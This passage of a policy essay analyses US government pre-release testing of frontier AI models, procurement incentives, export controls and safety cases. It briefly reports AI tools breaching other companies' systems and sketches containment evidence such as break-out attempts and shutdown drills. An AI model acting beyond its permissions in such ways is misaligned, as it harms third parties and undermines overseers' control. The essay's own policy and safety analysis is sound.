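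Participation could be either an eligibility condition or an evaluation factor. Tillipman thinks an evaluation factor could be more powerful at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Suppose a contract is worth $50 million in profit and participation costs a developer $3 million. If the developer is the only bidder to take part, its chance of winning rises from 30% to 40%, which adds $5 million to its expected profit. Once its rivals take part too, its chance falls back to 30%, but dropping out would reduce it to 20%. Every bidder therefore keeps paying the $3 million, even though none has an advantage. At that point, turning the factor into an eligibility condition would meet little resistance.

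### Whether any contract requires it yet

Tillipman wrote three weeks after the order and did not name any solicitation in which an agency asked for participation in pre-release testing. TechTarget warned only that participation might become an unofficial requirement for federal contractors. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements came closer to a testing requirement, since developers had to brief officials on what their future models might do, but a briefing is much less demanding than handing over an unreleased model for independent tests.

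The statutory route is the least advanced, because no law makes the NSA's process a condition of federal sales. The executive route has gone further. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, requires national security agencies to test their AI systems. An agency could use a developer's participation in the NSA's process as evidence of meeting this requirement. But the requirement applies to the systems those agencies use, so a developer could satisfy it without submitting every new model to the NSA before release.

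The General Services Administration's October clause lets the government run its own safety tests, and the Energy Department can ask suppliers about their red-teaming. According to published accounts, neither clause requires a supplier to have gone through the NSA's process. Flow-down terms, which pass contract requirements on to subcontractors, therefore can't spread such a requirement yet, though they could do so quickly if one appeared. Classified solicitations might already contain one.

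Tillipman's prediction is plausible because the cybersecurity standards for cloud services and defence contractors also began as policy and later became conditions of sale. But those standards became routine over years, and suppliers could prepare by reading them, which a developer cannot do if the threshold is secret.

### Pressure from export controls

Developers have already changed their releases at the government's request, but purchasing was probably not the main reason. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*) and restored them on 1 July.

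OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The government approved a broad launch 12 days later, according to an Axios report cited in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. The centre concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had reached the same conclusion from the order itself.

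The timing supports them, since OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its whole market for two models, a far larger threat than losing a federal contract. But OpenAI had promised early access before the controls, so fear of the controls can't explain its original decision to take part. It may explain why the company also agreed to restrict the launch.

In the model of the developer's choice, export controls increase L, the cost of a government penalty, while federal purchasing increases G, the value of government business. Both can encourage developers to participate in testing. But if developers are mostly responding to the threat of export controls, requiring the test in federal contracts would change little at the largest companies. It could matter more for a smaller developer that wants federal customers but whose models are not yet powerful enough to attract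 export controls.

### What the tests could do for safety

Government testers have some advantages over a developer's own staff. They don't depend on the product's success, and the NSA knows about real attacks that companies may never hear of. CAISI can also compare several developers' models using the same methods. If testers report a weakness early enough, the developer can fix it before attackers find it. This would improve testing, built-in safeguards and possibly security.

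The need for such testing was clear by the summer. Days before the White House finished the framework, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A benchmark of hacking ability would help identify models capable of such breaches, but it would not necessarily show whether a model would carry one out without permission, because that also depends on how the model behaves.

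The June order's process also covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons, ordinary errors and how well the developer protects its model weights. CAISI's national-security testing is broader, but the order gives no comparable label to its findings. If contracts reward only the NSA's test, developers could shift staff towards cyber evaluations and away from risks the government isn't measuring, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts.

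"Covered" means that a model has powerful cyber abilities, and Tillipman compares it to a risk label. It doesn't measure how good a model's safeguards are or how reliable the model is at other tasks, so a model below the threshold might still regularly invent medical advice. A hospital could choose a more dangerous product if it treats the label as a seal of approval, or miss the best tool for defending its network if it avoids covered models altogether.

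A contract that rewards only participation gives developers no reason to do well on the test. A developer's chance of winning, p, rises when it signs up and then stays the same whatever dangers the test reveals. To reward safety, the agency would have to score something the developer can improve, such as how often its safeguards stop testers from getting help with an attack, or how quickly it fixes the flaws they find.

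Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret but objects to also hiding the standard. A company that loses a contract can challenge the terms of a solicitation, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without finding out why.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the order is a good start. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the order for relying on executive discretion and trying to avoid accountability in the courts. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created useful foundations but should have made them mandatory. These views are compatible, since a law could require the tests and give companies a right to appeal.

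Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside assessors run tests, and limit the NSA to supplying classified details about threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more modest. It would keep the final decision with the government but use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. It also proposes published criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but the ones it names already work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a developer than from the Pentagon.

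### Delay and competition with China

Critics also worry that testing will slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases threaten to slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

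A month's delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have added 10% to that (an invented figure), a 30-day delay would cost about $565 million in sales. Even at its maximum, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement would pay less than a fifth of that per year on average. On these numbers, the agreement alone would not be a good enough reason to take part in testing.

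Thirty days is the maximum, and the actual delay may be much shorter because government testers can work while the developer finishes its own tests and prepares for the launch. The LessWrong essay says the cut from 90 days to 30 is probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. GPT-5.6 had its full launch 12 days after its limited launch, and some customers could use the model in between.

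Competition with China is also a reason to test. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official whom Klare quotes, thinks China may be closer to a model like Mythos than many American policymakers hope. If so, American hospitals and utilities need early access to the best defensive tools before attackers have something similar. Competition is a stronger objection to limits on release that continue after testing, because these reduce American developers' sales without stopping Chinese developers from building equivalent models.

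### Required reviews and safety cases

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that the government require a safety review for federal contracts. The main advantage of making the review a condition of eligibility is that a developer could not win business by skipping it and offering a lower price or earlier delivery. A central reviewer could also develop skills that individual agencies lack.

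The main difficulty is deciding what counts as passing. A low standard would let every established supplier pass and give none a reason to improve, while a high one could leave an agency with no supplier. The review would also need rules for updates, because a developer might change its model or filters the week after passing. Brundage and colleagues offer a useful answer in their proposal for independent audits, which would require every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

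A safety case is a supplier's structured argument, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. In a prize-winning project for a 2024 course on AI governance, Madalina Nicolai proposed using safety cases in American and British government purchasing and argued that agencies could do so without changing their existing purchasing frameworks. That seems right, since an agency can ask for a safety case in a solicitation and score it.

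Suppose a hospital wants a covered model to search its own software for flaws. The supplier's main claim is that the model will not damage patient systems or attack other organizations' systems. To support this, the supplier argues that the model can reach only a copy of the hospital's network, that it refuses requests to attack other targets, and that staff can stop it within a minute. The evidence might include an outside team's attempts to break out of the copy, adversarial test results, and records of practice shutdowns.

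The hospital can then question each part. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help and all of them fail, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1%. (With no successes in n attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) But 100,000 similar attempts a year could produce up to 100 successes, and real attackers may be more inventive than the testers. The supplier would therefore need evidence beyond a single test score that the isolated network and the staff could contain a failure.

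Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with such a long record was already safe. An AI supplier might assume the same about a popular chatbot, so the buyer needs someone skilled and independent to look for reasons the safety case could be wrong.

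A required review is better suited to questions about the whole developer, such as how it protects model weights or decides to release a model, because the answers matter to every buyer and it makes sense to check them once. A safety case is better for deciding whether a model is suitable for a particular hospital or weapon. An agency could make passing the review a condition of eligibility and use the quality of the safety case as an evaluation factor, so that suppliers that had passed the review would still gain by improving. Preparing a safety case would be hard to justify for a tool that summarizes public documents, and small suppliers would probably need the frontier developer's help to provide the evidence.
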